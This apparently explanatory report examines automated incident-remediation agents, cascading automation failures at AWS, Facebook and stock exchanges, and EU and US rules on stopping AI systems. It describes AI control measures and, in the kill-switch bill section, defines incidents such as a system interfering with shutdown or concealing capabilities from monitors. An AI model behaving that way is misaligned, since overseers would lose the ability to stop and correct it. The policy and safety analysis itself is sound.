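When Cai and colleagues removed the gate entirely, recovery fell by 14 to 20 points because risky actions caused further failures. This is hard to reconcile with the rise to 94%. At 0.3, the gate stops only restarts and drains whose blast radius is close to the largest, so those few actions would have to cause nearly all the extra failures. Removing the replica lowered recovery by 10 to 12 points in the two worst-affected scenarios, a memory leak and a bad setting.

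### Choosing not to act

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, gave their software three alternatives to a repair. It can escalate to a person, wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing. Training looks for decisions that

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ ε

E is the average over many incidents, t is the position of a decision within an incident, and γ gives later decisions less weight. The reward r is +1 if an action resolves the incident, 0 for a partial repair or an escalation, and negative for a failure. The cost c is 1 for a false repair (one that fails or makes matters worse) and 0 otherwise. The operator sets the limit ε, which was 0.10 in the main test.

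Each proposed action must also pass three separate checks, on its blast radius, the chance that it can't be reversed, and uncertainty. The software measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of five models differ. It ranks the passing actions by a score based 60% on results in similar past incidents and 40% on a value learned in training.

In one example, a network fault cut off a payment service. Restarting the service looked most likely to work, but its irreversibility score of 0.59 exceeded the limit of 0.55. The software drained connections instead and resolved the incident in 52 seconds. With a single combined score, the restart's high chance of success might have outweighed the risk to payments in progress.

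The tests covered 11 types of fault in Train Ticket, a booking application with 41 services. False repairs fell from 18.3% with a fixed runbook to 11.2%, still above the researchers' 10% limit. Success rose from 76.1% to 78.6%, but this includes incidents that people resolved after an escalation.

If the reported false-repair rates follow the formula, they are averages over all decisions, including those where the software handed the incident to a person and so couldn't make a false repair. Dividing each rate by the share of incidents the software kept gives the rate for those incidents alone, which is higher.

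| Method | False repairs, all decisions | Escalated to people | False repairs among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 18.3% | 0% | 18.3% |
| Language model without a risk check | 21.4% | 0% | 21.4% |
| Standard constrained learning with one risk score | 13.2% | 28.4% | 18.4% |
| Full method with a fixed escalation threshold | 12.4% | 43.8% | 22.1% |
| Full method | 11.2% | 36.5% | 17.6% |

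By this measure, the full method was hardly more accurate than the runbook when it did act. Most of its safety came from acting less often. That can still be worthwhile, but it takes up more of the operator's staff time.

To compare how well several learning methods chose which cases to escalate, Dai and colleagues adjusted each one to escalate about 34% of decisions. Their own method had a false-repair rate of 11.4%, compared with 13.8% for the closest rival, so it was somewhat better at choosing. This comparison did not include the runbook. In ablation tests, the false-repair rate rose to 20.1% when they removed the method's three checks and to 15.2% when they replaced the checks with a single score.

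The software escalates less when the on-call staff are busy. At 80% load it escalated 2.8% of decisions, compared with 7.2% under a fixed threshold. This protects staff from too many requests, but they are busiest during a major outage, when a wrong repair may do the most harm. At such times, waiting or taking a small reversible step would be safer than making a repair that the software would normally have escalated. The study's training records also came from a simulated operator that chose a quarter of its actions at random, so they are not evidence of how real engineers decide.

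### AIR: repairing an agent's own mistakes

AIR gives an agent rules for detecting and remedying damage it has just done. To test it, Xiao and colleagues gave agents risky tasks and counted only those in which an incident occurred. The paper reports a remediation rate of more than 95%, but this doesn't hold for every type of agent.

| Type of agent | Incidents | Detected | Remedied |
|---|---|---|---|
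| Coding | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 considered reversible |
| Physical or simulated world | 143 | 143 | 134 (93.7%) |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 (91.5%) |

The coding figures leave out 445 incidents in categories that the paper treats as irreversible, such as posting a sensitive file online. AIR can at best prevent such incidents from happening again.

The written remedies helped. When agents had to work out their own, success fell from 92.3% to 81.0% in the simulated world and from 97.7% to 76.6% in the browser, where the researchers counted only detected incidents. The preventive rules that AIR wrote itself cut incidents among 100 coding tasks from 54 to six and then to none. But all three rounds used the same tasks, so the results are little evidence of how well the rules work on new ones.

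AIR raised no false alarms on 50 harmless tasks in the simulated world, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 5.8%. It raised none on 35 browser tasks either, but the agent completed only eight of them. The checks made harmless tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

### A report from a production network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair a major cloud provider's network. Malik works for Microsoft's Azure Networking group. Separate agents receive an incident, plan a repair, carry it out and verify it. The agents start by advising people and gain authority to act on a type of incident after a sustained record of success. If failures rise, a circuit breaker removes that authority.

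Malik reports that the agents resolved over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories and took an unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases. Malik also claims "zero critical incidents" and says that no action exceeded its predicted blast radius.

The paper doesn't report how many incidents the agents handled or how many categories they covered, and it gives the rollback rate only as "a small percentage". It also cites no outside verification. Without a count, the absence of critical incidents is hard to interpret. If the agents took 300 actions, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 100, while 30,000 actions would lower that limit to about one in 10,000.

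The success rate is also partly due to the design, since agents gain authority only over incidents they already handle well. That is a sensible way to run a network, but the 90% doesn't predict how agents would do on the incidents still left to people. The figure for unnecessary actions, as Malik defines them, excludes wrong repairs of real faults, which may be more dangerous.

### From the test system to production

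A replica can reveal only the failures that its builders included. GuardedAct's stand-in programs copy the services' recent measurements and the connections between them, but don't run the services' code. They would probably have missed the bug behind Cloudflare's December 2025 outage, which appeared only when the real firewall skipped a particular type of rule. A full copy would be more accurate but slower and more expensive, and still might not contain the production data that triggers a fault.

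Tests also end quickly. Dai and colleagues count an incident as resolved if measurements recover within 60 seconds, so restarting a program that leaks memory would pass even if its memory filled up again hours later.

Rare faults are even harder to test, because repeating a trial doesn't add new faults. GuardedAct's 500 trials measure performance on five faults fairly precisely, but they give little evidence about performance on any other fault.

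Dai and colleagues injected one fault at a time. With 11 types of fault and 41 services, there are 451 possible single faults but about 100,000 possible pairs. Two faults at once can also cause errors in a safeguard that undoes changes when total severity rises. Suppose STRATUS fixes one fault and lowers severity by five, while a second fault spreads and raises it by seven. The total rises by two, so STRATUS undoes the good repair. If the second fault instead clears up by itself, STRATUS may keep a harmful change because the total fell. Attackers could cause the same errors by planting false measurements.

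Results also look better when the same people choose the faults and write the rules. Xiao and colleagues wrote AIR's rules from the risk categories in their test sets. When a language model wrote the rules instead, detection of coding incidents fell from about 96% to 85%, even though the model had seen example tasks from the same collection.

Yang and colleagues used a stricter test for AOI's Observer. They trained it on 11 types of fault and tested it on 63 other tasks, most of which involved types absent from the training data. Its overall score rose from 33.7% to 42.9%, but its success at repairs stayed at 14.3%. An operator choosing a remediation agent could go further by having a separate team inject faults that the agent's developers have never seen, sometimes two at a time, and log every harmful command, even when the repair succeeds.

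## What goes wrong when machines respond without a person?

Most tests of remediation agents involve one fault and one repair at a time. A large system runs many automatic repairs at once, and together they can cause an outage even if each follows its rule correctly. The best-documented examples come from cloud services and stock exchanges and did not involve AI. Public accounts of AI agents whose repairs caused harm are still scarce, and companies may dispute them, as Amazon disputes Kiro's part in the December 2025 outage. But AI systems rely on the same kinds of servers, health checks and restarts, so they can fail in the same ways.

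### Removing healthy servers

A load balancer shares requests among servers. It regularly sends each server a test request, called a health check, and stops using any server that fails. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and the total load is 850. A brief network fault makes two healthy servers fail their checks, one after the other.

| Servers in use | Requests a second for each | State of the servers |
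|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | Healthy |
| 9 | 94 | Healthy, but close to the limit |
| 8 | 106 | Overloaded, and starting to fail health checks |
| 7 | 121 | More overloaded, and failing faster |
| 5 | 170 | Close to complete failure |

Suppose two false alarms cause a load balancer to remove two of its ten servers. The other eight then get more work than they can handle, so they slow down and fail their own health checks, this time because of a real problem. The load balancer removes them too, which can leave all ten out of service.

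A cap on removals prevents this cascade. If the load balancer may remove only one server at a time, it keeps the second one in use despite the failed check, and nine servers then handle 94 requests a second each.

The cap does harm when the second alarm is true, because the dead server stays in use and receives one request in nine, so 11% of requests fail until somebody replaces it. Without the cap, the other eight servers could answer at most 800 of the 850 requests, so at least 6% would fail. The cap is therefore slightly worse than no cap if overloaded servers can reject the excess requests and keep working, and much better if they collapse.

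The right cap also depends on the load. At 950 requests a second, nine servers would have to handle 106 each, so the load balancer shouldn't remove any. At night, with 400 requests a second, it could safely remove five. The operator can have the software calculate the cap from the current load or buy an eleventh server. With eleven, two false removals leave nine servers in use, but the operator pays for 10% more hardware all year.

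### Overload that outlasts its cause

Putting the two healthy servers back may not end the outage. In a metastable failure, a system stays overloaded after the event that overloaded it has passed, because something inside the system keeps the load high. Often, programs keep it high by repeating requests that aren't answered in time.

Suppose 10,000 requests pile up in a queue during the cascade. All ten servers then return and together answer 1,000 requests a second, so a new request waits ten seconds. The programs that sent the requests time out after two seconds and retry once. The servers now receive 850 new requests and 850 retries every second, or 1,700 in total, so the queue grows. The servers work at full capacity, but nearly every answer arrives after the request has timed out.

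*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes a simulated server whose queue was still full 600 seconds after the extra load had gone. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Repeated requests sustained more than half of these failures. The earlier study also found that at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable failures.

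*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) explains that researchers usually sort metastable failures by whether the initial shock and the effect that sustains the failure each add work or reduce capacity. Automated remediation can reduce capacity by removing healthy servers and add work by repeating failed requests.

To end the overload, the operator can admit only 800 requests a second and reject the rest immediately. The servers then have 200 requests a second to spare and clear the queue in 50 seconds. After that, answers arrive in time and the repeats stop. But during those 50 seconds the service rejects more than half of the requests it receives.

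Limiting repeats in advance is gentler. If programs may repeat no more than 10% of their requests, the load is at most 935 requests a second, and the queue clears by itself in about two and a half minutes. The drawback is that on ordinary days, when a second attempt would often succeed, the limit sometimes prevents it.

### Programs that work against each other

On 19 and 20 October 2025, AWS had an outage in Northern Virginia that lasted more than 14 hours. It began in DynamoDB, a database on which many customers and other AWS services depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* attributes the outage to conventional automation and does not mention AI.

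Programs find DynamoDB through DNS (the Domain Name System), which translates names into the numerical addresses of servers. AWS constantly changes these addresses as it adds servers and replaces broken ones. One program, the Planner, writes plans that list which servers to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently from separate groups of data centres.

Suppose an Enactor picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in use and then gets delayed. (The plan numbers are invented.) Meanwhile, the Planner writes many more plans, and another Enactor applies plan 150 everywhere and starts deleting much older plans. The delayed Enactor then reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces plan 150 with plan 100, because it doesn't repeat the check. The other Enactor deletes plan 100 as out of date, which leaves the address with no servers because plan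 100 is now in use.

This also left the DNS records in an inconsistent state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them. They identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes and had restored all the records by 2:25 am.

| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's main address loses its servers |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit new work and start restarting the system that manages physical servers |
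| 5:28 am | Customers can start new virtual machines again, though many requests still fail |
| 6:52 am | Monitoring detects faulty health checks in a load-balancing service |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off that service's automatic failover |
| 2:09 pm | Engineers switch it back on |

To prevent the race, an Enactor should compare the plans and write the new one in a single step. The clean-up should also not delete a plan that is in use. Both measures make the programs depend on a shared record. AWS had made the three Enactors independent so that one could fail without stopping the others, but if the shared record becomes unavailable, none of them can update anything.

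AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans. The company calls this automation crucial for adding capacity and handling hardware failures, so its staff presumably had to manage those changes more slowly.

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, did not recover when DNS was restored. Its management system holds a temporary lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it regularly. Many leases expired during the DynamoDB outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, which kept it overloaded even though the outage was over. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they cleared the queues by limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines. Because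 of the limits, customers kept getting "request limit exceeded" errors. AWS began to relax the limits at 11:23 am.

Next, a backlog of network settings meant that new virtual machines started without a working connection. The load-balancing service put some of them into use anyway, and they alternately failed and passed health checks. The service kept removing capacity and putting it back, which overloaded the health checks and delayed them. The delays triggered automatic failover, which stops sending traffic to an entire group of data centres. If an application is spread equally over three groups, losing one raises the load on each of the other two by half.

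Engineers ended these connection errors by switching off automatic failover so that all healthy capacity could return to service. For the next four and a half hours, the service would not have failed over automatically if a group of data centres had broken down. AWS has since promised a "velocity control mechanism", which limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. A load balancer can also filter out some of the flickering by waiting for three failed checks in a row before it removes a server. With a check every ten seconds, this delays the removal of a server that has actually failed by about 20 seconds.

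Automatic repair also prolonged the outage for some customers of Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large datasets. When the credentials on a Redshift machine expire, software replaces the machine. During the outage, the software began replacements although EC2 could not supply new machines, so groups of machines got stuck partway through the process and customers could not query their data. AWS restored the last of these groups at 4:05 am on 21 October, almost 26 hours after it had repaired DNS. The repair software may not have caused all of this delay, because AWS doesn't say how well the old machines would have worked with expired credentials.

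The obvious precaution is to have the replacement ready before taking the old machine out of service. An operator without spare machines must then leave a faulty one in use until a replacement is available. A remediation agent that restarts copies of a language model needs the same precaution, because the processors that run large models are expensive and the operator may have few to spare.

### Losing the tools needed for the repair

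A safety response can also disconnect the people who would repair the system. According to ThousandEyes' *4 Reasons Facebook Went Down So Badly Last Week*, this happened to Facebook on 4 October 2021, in an outage that lasted almost six hours. The outage did not involve AI.

During routine maintenance, somebody issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that connects Facebook's data centres, but the command disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands, much as a policy engine checks an agent's actions. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a bug kept the tool from stopping this one.

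Facebook's DNS servers then responded automatically. When they cannot reach the data centres, they withdraw the announcements that other networks use to find them. This is sensible if one site has a bad connection, because users can go to another. But all the sites lost contact with the data centres at once, so they all withdrew their announcements. The DNS servers "became unreachable even though they were still operational", according to Facebook's engineering post, quoted in Communications of the ACM. The outage therefore looked at first like a DNS failure to outsiders, as Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* recounts.

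Users would have lost Facebook even if DNS had kept working, because the data centres were disconnected. The loss of DNS made recovery harder because staff used it too. CircleID's *Numerous Lessons We Can Learn From the Facebook Outage and Its Mistakes* (2021) quotes an employee who told NBC News that there was "no internal tooling" and that staff couldn't reach tools supplied by other companies.

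A cap would help here too. If a few DNS sites never withdrew, names would still work, though some users would reach a site that couldn't connect them to anything. Staff also need backup access, as at Cloudflare, and it should have its own network connection, logins and addresses. This costs money and gives attackers another way in. It may also fail unnoticed unless somebody tests it regularly.

AWS had a milder version of the problem in 2025. Its engineers had to repair important internal tools before they could continue the recovery, and customers could not open support cases until 2:40 am. The support website had moved to another region as planned. It was also supposed to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding, but the system returned invalid answers instead, so the website kept using it and locked out legitimate customers. The website could test whether the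 answers are plausible, but a strict test might bypass the check when it had correctly refused someone.

A remediation agent needs access to its language model as well as its tools, so it can't start if the model runs in the region that has failed. The operator can keep a second model elsewhere, or a few fixed scripts on separate machines, but has to maintain this backup even if it is never used, and the scripts will handle fewer faults than the agent would.

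### Halts in one market and prices in another

Stock exchanges have studied automatic stops for decades, and their records show how people change their behaviour around them. On 24 August 2015, American shares fell sharply as trading began. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the most heavily traded fund was more than 5% below its previous close before the market opened.

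The rules then in force paused trading in a single security for at least five minutes if its price stayed at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. The pauses fell mainly on exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold many shares but trade like one. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, counted pauses in 302 of 1,569 ETFs. Some paused repeatedly. ETFs accounted for about 85% of all halts that day, according to one estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

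Normally, if an ETF becomes cheaper than the shares it holds, professional traders buy it and its price recovers. Traders need to know what the shares are worth to do this, as the SEC's chair explained in a speech reported in Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016). But on August 24, safeguards against a crash kept nearly half of the securities that ETFs held from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Without those prices, traders had good reason to avoid the funds.

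This can't be the whole explanation. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently, although its shares are listed on Nasdaq, not in New York. Gerig and Murphy found that ETFs with the largest drops in available orders were five times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and that those with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely. They measured the orders in the first minute, probably before most of the pauses. Traders had already begun to withdraw, so the pauses were at least partly a result of the turmoil.

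Exchanges later changed how they set the first reference price for a security that doesn't trade in the opening auction. The number of pauses then fell by more than 75%, according to Hughes in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*. Removing needless pauses does harm if it also removes useful ones. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang found in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* that sudden price swings that quickly reversed were rarer under these rules than before any such limits existed.

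AI services can depend on each other. If a circuit breaker stops a service that checks facts, the chatbot that relies on it may keep running with nothing to check its answers against. The operator can stop both together, but that causes a larger outage.

### Do people rush to act before a halt?

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the main index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. On 4 January, the index reached the second threshold about six minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. On 7 January, it took about a minute. Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reports that the regulator suspended the mechanism after four days and said its "negative effect" had outweighed the positive one, but denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump.

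Many people blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt sell before it, which pushes the price towards the threshold. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of the effect, in which investors are less willing to hold shares they may soon be unable to sell, so the price has to drop further to attract buyers. The paper also examines trading in American stock futures from 2013 to 2020. Prices became more volatile and trading grew heavier as the market approached a threshold (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*), though part of that pattern might appear in any large fall, even without a breaker.

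Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, used more than 30 million observations from China's four halts and found that share prices tended to fall further as the index neared a threshold. The effect was stronger for the halt that closed the market for the day. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility.

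American evidence points the other way. In March 2020, US markets halted trading four times after falls of 7%. The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) also concluded that the evidence did not support a magnet effect at the 7% threshold or at the next one, 13%. On 11 March, for example, the market fell by just over 6% but did not reach 7%. After each of the four halts it fell further, but it never reached 13%.

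Exchanges and trading firms wrote that report, and they had an interest in defending a mechanism they run. The March 2020 halts are also a weak test. Three of the four came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second, so traders had little time to rush. The working group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, the only one that closes the American market for the day, because the market has never come near it under the current rules.

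The two sets of findings may both be right, because under China's rules traders faced a longer closure and had less time to act before it. After China's first halt, a further fall of about 2% from the price at the halt closed the market for the day. After an American halt at 7%, the market must fall about another 6.5% to trigger a second halt, which lasts only 15 minutes.

*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) compared trading around 1,513 pauses in individual shares on Nasdaq with similar price movements from before the pause rule existed. It found that some traders became more willing to bet against a price movement because they knew a pause would protect them, which helped break the trend. But volatility rose before the pauses and stayed higher for up to 30 minutes afterwards, and trading became more expensive.

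Regulators can weaken the magnet effect by setting thresholds further apart and keeping halts short, but then a real panic can go further before anything stops it. In 1997 American exchanges' circuit breaker closed the market for the day after prices fell about 7%. The industry judged the breaker too sensitive, and the exchanges raised the first threshold to 10%. In May 2010 prices fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt, so the exchanges lowered the first threshold to 7%.

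Customers of an AI service could react to a threshold in the same way. If the service announces that it will reject new jobs at 95% load, a business that sees the load at 90% has a reason to submit tomorrow's jobs immediately. The operator could keep the threshold secret, but that would make it harder for honest customers to plan. Limiting how many jobs each customer can submit would be fairer, but it would delay a few customers with genuine surges.

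### Triggering a response on purpose

If software responds automatically to a signal, anyone who can fake the signal can trigger the response. For example, a website might lock an account after five wrong passwords. The rule stops people from guessing passwords, but also lets anyone who knows a username lock that user out.

AI systems have more signals that an attacker can fake, and faking them doesn't require breaking into anything. Suppose an operator's software disables a refund tool for everyone after 20 suspicious requests in ten minutes. One person could send 20 such requests, without expecting any money, and leave thousands of honest customers without refunds. A competitor could file false complaints to shut down an agent whose circuit breaker reacts to complaints.

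The best protection against false data is to respond only to the account or source that sent the signal, so that the data mainly harms whoever sent it. But an attacker with 20 accounts can send one suspicious request from each and stay below each account's limit. The operator therefore still needs a limit for the whole service, but can set it higher.

The operator can also require two signals from different sources, such as suspicious requests and an unusual rise in refunds paid. Faking both is harder, but the software will miss more real attacks. If each signal appears in 90% of real attacks, independently of the other, both appear in only 81%. An operator might therefore let one signal slow the tool down and require both to switch it off.

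### Repairs that hide the cause

A repair that works can keep people from noticing that something is wrong. Suppose a program on each of ten servers uses up all its memory every six hours, and a supervisor program restarts it in 30 seconds. Each server is down for two minutes a day, at different times from the others, so customers hardly notice, and the log shows 40 successful repairs a day.

Then the operator installs a new version on all ten servers at once. Their memory now fills up at the same time, and the whole service goes down for 30 seconds every six hours. If traffic doubles and memory fills twice as fast, it goes down every three hours. The fault is no worse than before, but it went unnoticed when the servers restarted at different times.

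AI agents can hide faults by retrying failed calls. Suppose a tool fails on 20% of calls, and the agent makes up to three attempts. If the failures are independent, only 0.8% of tasks fail, and the operator may see no reason to investigate. If the tool's failure rate rises to 50%, 12.5% of tasks fail. An operator who measured how often the first attempt failed would have seen the problem much earlier.

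Operators can count automated repairs and alert a person when the same one happens too often, for example three times in a day. Staff then spend time on faults that haven't yet hurt anyone, and they may start to ignore the alerts. A stricter rule would stop the software from repeating the repair, but then the service stays down until somebody arrives. That is worthwhile if the repair may do damage, as repeatedly restoring a database can, but the software can usually keep doing harmless restarts while a person investigates.

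### Repairs that destroy evidence

Restarting a program erases its working memory, which may contain the only record of what went wrong. Rebuilding a server can also delete its logs. If an attacker caused the fault, the repair may remove evidence of how the attacker got in and what else they reached.

To understand an AI agent's bad action, investigators need the system prompt, the documents the agent retrieved, the results of its tool calls and the exact model version. Ordinary logs often omit this evidence. Investigators can't count on reproducing the action by repeating the request, because a language model may answer differently.

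The software can save a copy of the system's memory before it repairs anything, but saving 64 gigabytes at one gigabyte a second takes 64 seconds. If the fault does $1,000 of harm a minute, it does about $1,070 of harm during the copying. The copy may also contain customers' conversations and passwords, so the operator has to protect it and eventually delete it.

Preserving only one faulty server often takes fewer resources. If ten servers have the same fault, the operator can take one out of service, freeze it for investigators and restart the other nine. In the earlier example, nine servers could handle 850 requests a second, though with little to spare. This doesn't work if only one server has the fault or if each one holds different data. For agents, it is better to send a record of each step to separate storage as it happens. That adds a little delay and a storage bill, but the record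 survives any later repair.

### Operators who lose practice

Automation usually takes over the easy repairs first and leaves people with the rare and difficult ones. Suppose four engineers handle 120 incidents a year, or 30 each. If software takes over 90% of them, each engineer handles three a year. Those three are harder than average, and they may involve the automation itself, which the engineers now also have to understand.

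The AWS outage shows that such cases can be difficult even for experienced staff. Engineers had to work out how to recover the server-management system during the outage because nobody had written a procedure for that kind of collapse. AWS's account doesn't suggest that they had lost any skill, but a team that had handled only three incidents that year would probably have found the recovery harder.

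Exchanges deal with this by testing the messages for market-wide halts four times a year, although such a halt had happened only once before 2020. In March 2020 the futures exchange CME still had to halt trading manually, about a minute after each stock-market halt, once it had heard the announcement on a conference call. The working group reports that there was some uncertainty among firms at the first halt and that it eased with experience. Shares also reopened fastest after the fourth halt, although that one followed a gradual fall in the middle of the day, when prices were easier to judge.

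A four-hour exercise every three months would take the four engineers a total of 64 hours a year. An exercise on a copy of the system is safe but may leave out the complications that matter most. Switching off the automation on the live system for an afternoon is more realistic but puts customers at risk if the engineers are slow. The operator can reduce that risk by choosing a quiet time and keeping the automation ready to take over. Engineers can also handle some real incidents themselves, with the software's proposed repair hidden until they have chosen their own. This slows the repairs, so it suits only faults that do little harm in the meantime.

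## What do laws and official guidance require?

As of December 2026, no EU or US federal rule in effect expressly requires AI developers to keep a way to shut down their models. The EU has adopted such a requirement for high-risk systems, but it doesn't apply until December 2027. In the United States, a bill that would require a kill switch for the most powerful models is in a House committee, and California is studying a similar requirement. Trading firms in the EU have had to keep a kill switch since 2018 and must test it every year.

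### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or controls a medical device. It divides these duties between the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it at work. A bank that buys a credit-scoring program is a deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the human oversight rules, which require the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can monitor its operation and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state".

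The Act doesn't define a safe state, and the right one depends on the system. A program that ranks job applicants can stop after any applicant without hurting anyone. If software that controls a drug pump stops, the patient may get no medicine, so a safe halt might mean continuing the last approved dose and calling a nurse. The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so some providers may argue that their system needs no separate stop control.

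Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to stop the system, and neither requires nor forbids software that stops it automatically. The provider must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is probably weak protection, given how many of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive that requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

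Article 20 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system if they have reason to think it breaks the Act's requirements. They must also tell distributors and deployers. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

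If a hiring tool starts rejecting nearly every applicant over 50 after an update, the employer must suspend it on reasonable suspicion, without waiting for proof. The provider must then correct the tool or take it out of use. Article 20 doesn't mention rollback, but restoring the previous version would probably count as a correction if that version met the requirements. Article 26 doesn't specify when the employer may start using the tool again. It also refers to suspending the system, so an employer that disabled only the faulty scoring feature couldn't be sure it had complied.

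These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the AI Act lists by use, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Until then, the AI Act does not prevent a provider from selling a high-risk system without a stop control, although other product-safety rules may require one.

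### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Act classes models that can do many kinds of task, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, as "general-purpose" models. Their developers have separate duties, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Its powers are in Articles 91 to 93, as shown in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to comply with the Act. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

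These powers suit a danger that develops over weeks, but they are too slow to stop an agent that is deleting files. Before the Commission can order measures against a systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale risk from the most capable models), an evaluation must raise a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting any measures.

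A recall order also works only if the developer can carry it out. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse all requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A company that has published a model's weights can stop offering the download, but it can't shut down the copies that other people already run.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The draft that Lieu published would give most of the work to the Department of Homeland Security, which would have 90 days after enactment to write detailed rules.

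The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices, and if the company operates the system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and other non-commercial uses are exempt.

Both thresholds may have effects the sponsors did not intend. A model that needs 45 million hours of processor time costs $112.5 million at $2.50 an hour but $90 million at $2, so a fall in price would take it below the $100 million threshold without making it less powerful. The revenue test refers to income from the covered technology itself, so, read strictly, it exempts a model released in June 2026 until at least January 2027, because the model earned nothing in 2025. The department could close this gap, since the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule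 within 90 days and then every year.

| Measure | Position in the bill |
|---|---|
| Stop the system from producing output | Required |
| End users' access | Required |
| Suspend one account, user or pattern of use | Required |
| Shut the system down | Required |
| Slow the system or cut its computing power | The department must consider requiring it |
| Disable or restrict one capability | The department must consider requiring it |
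| Move dependent work to a backup or an earlier version | The department must consider requiring it |

The measures with the narrowest effects are among those the department only has to consider. If the department left them out, a company could comply with a switch that turns everything off, even if it had no way to disable only the model's ability to run code. Returning to an earlier version also takes the most preparation, because the company has to keep the old model available and customers have to know that their prompts and tools still work with it. The bill does require the department to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

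A bill introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Moran would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes this as a power to order a slowdown or a shutdown. The order would have to be proportionate and could include any of the four required measures. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance.

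An order is possible only after a "covered incident" has occurred. A system's interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, or concealment of its capabilities from a monitor, would count even if no one was harmed. So would a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Other unintended conduct would count only if it killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.

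A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in effect meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if the Secretary doesn't respond in that time, the request is denied. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last a week before the company got an answer, though the company could also go to a federal appeals court.

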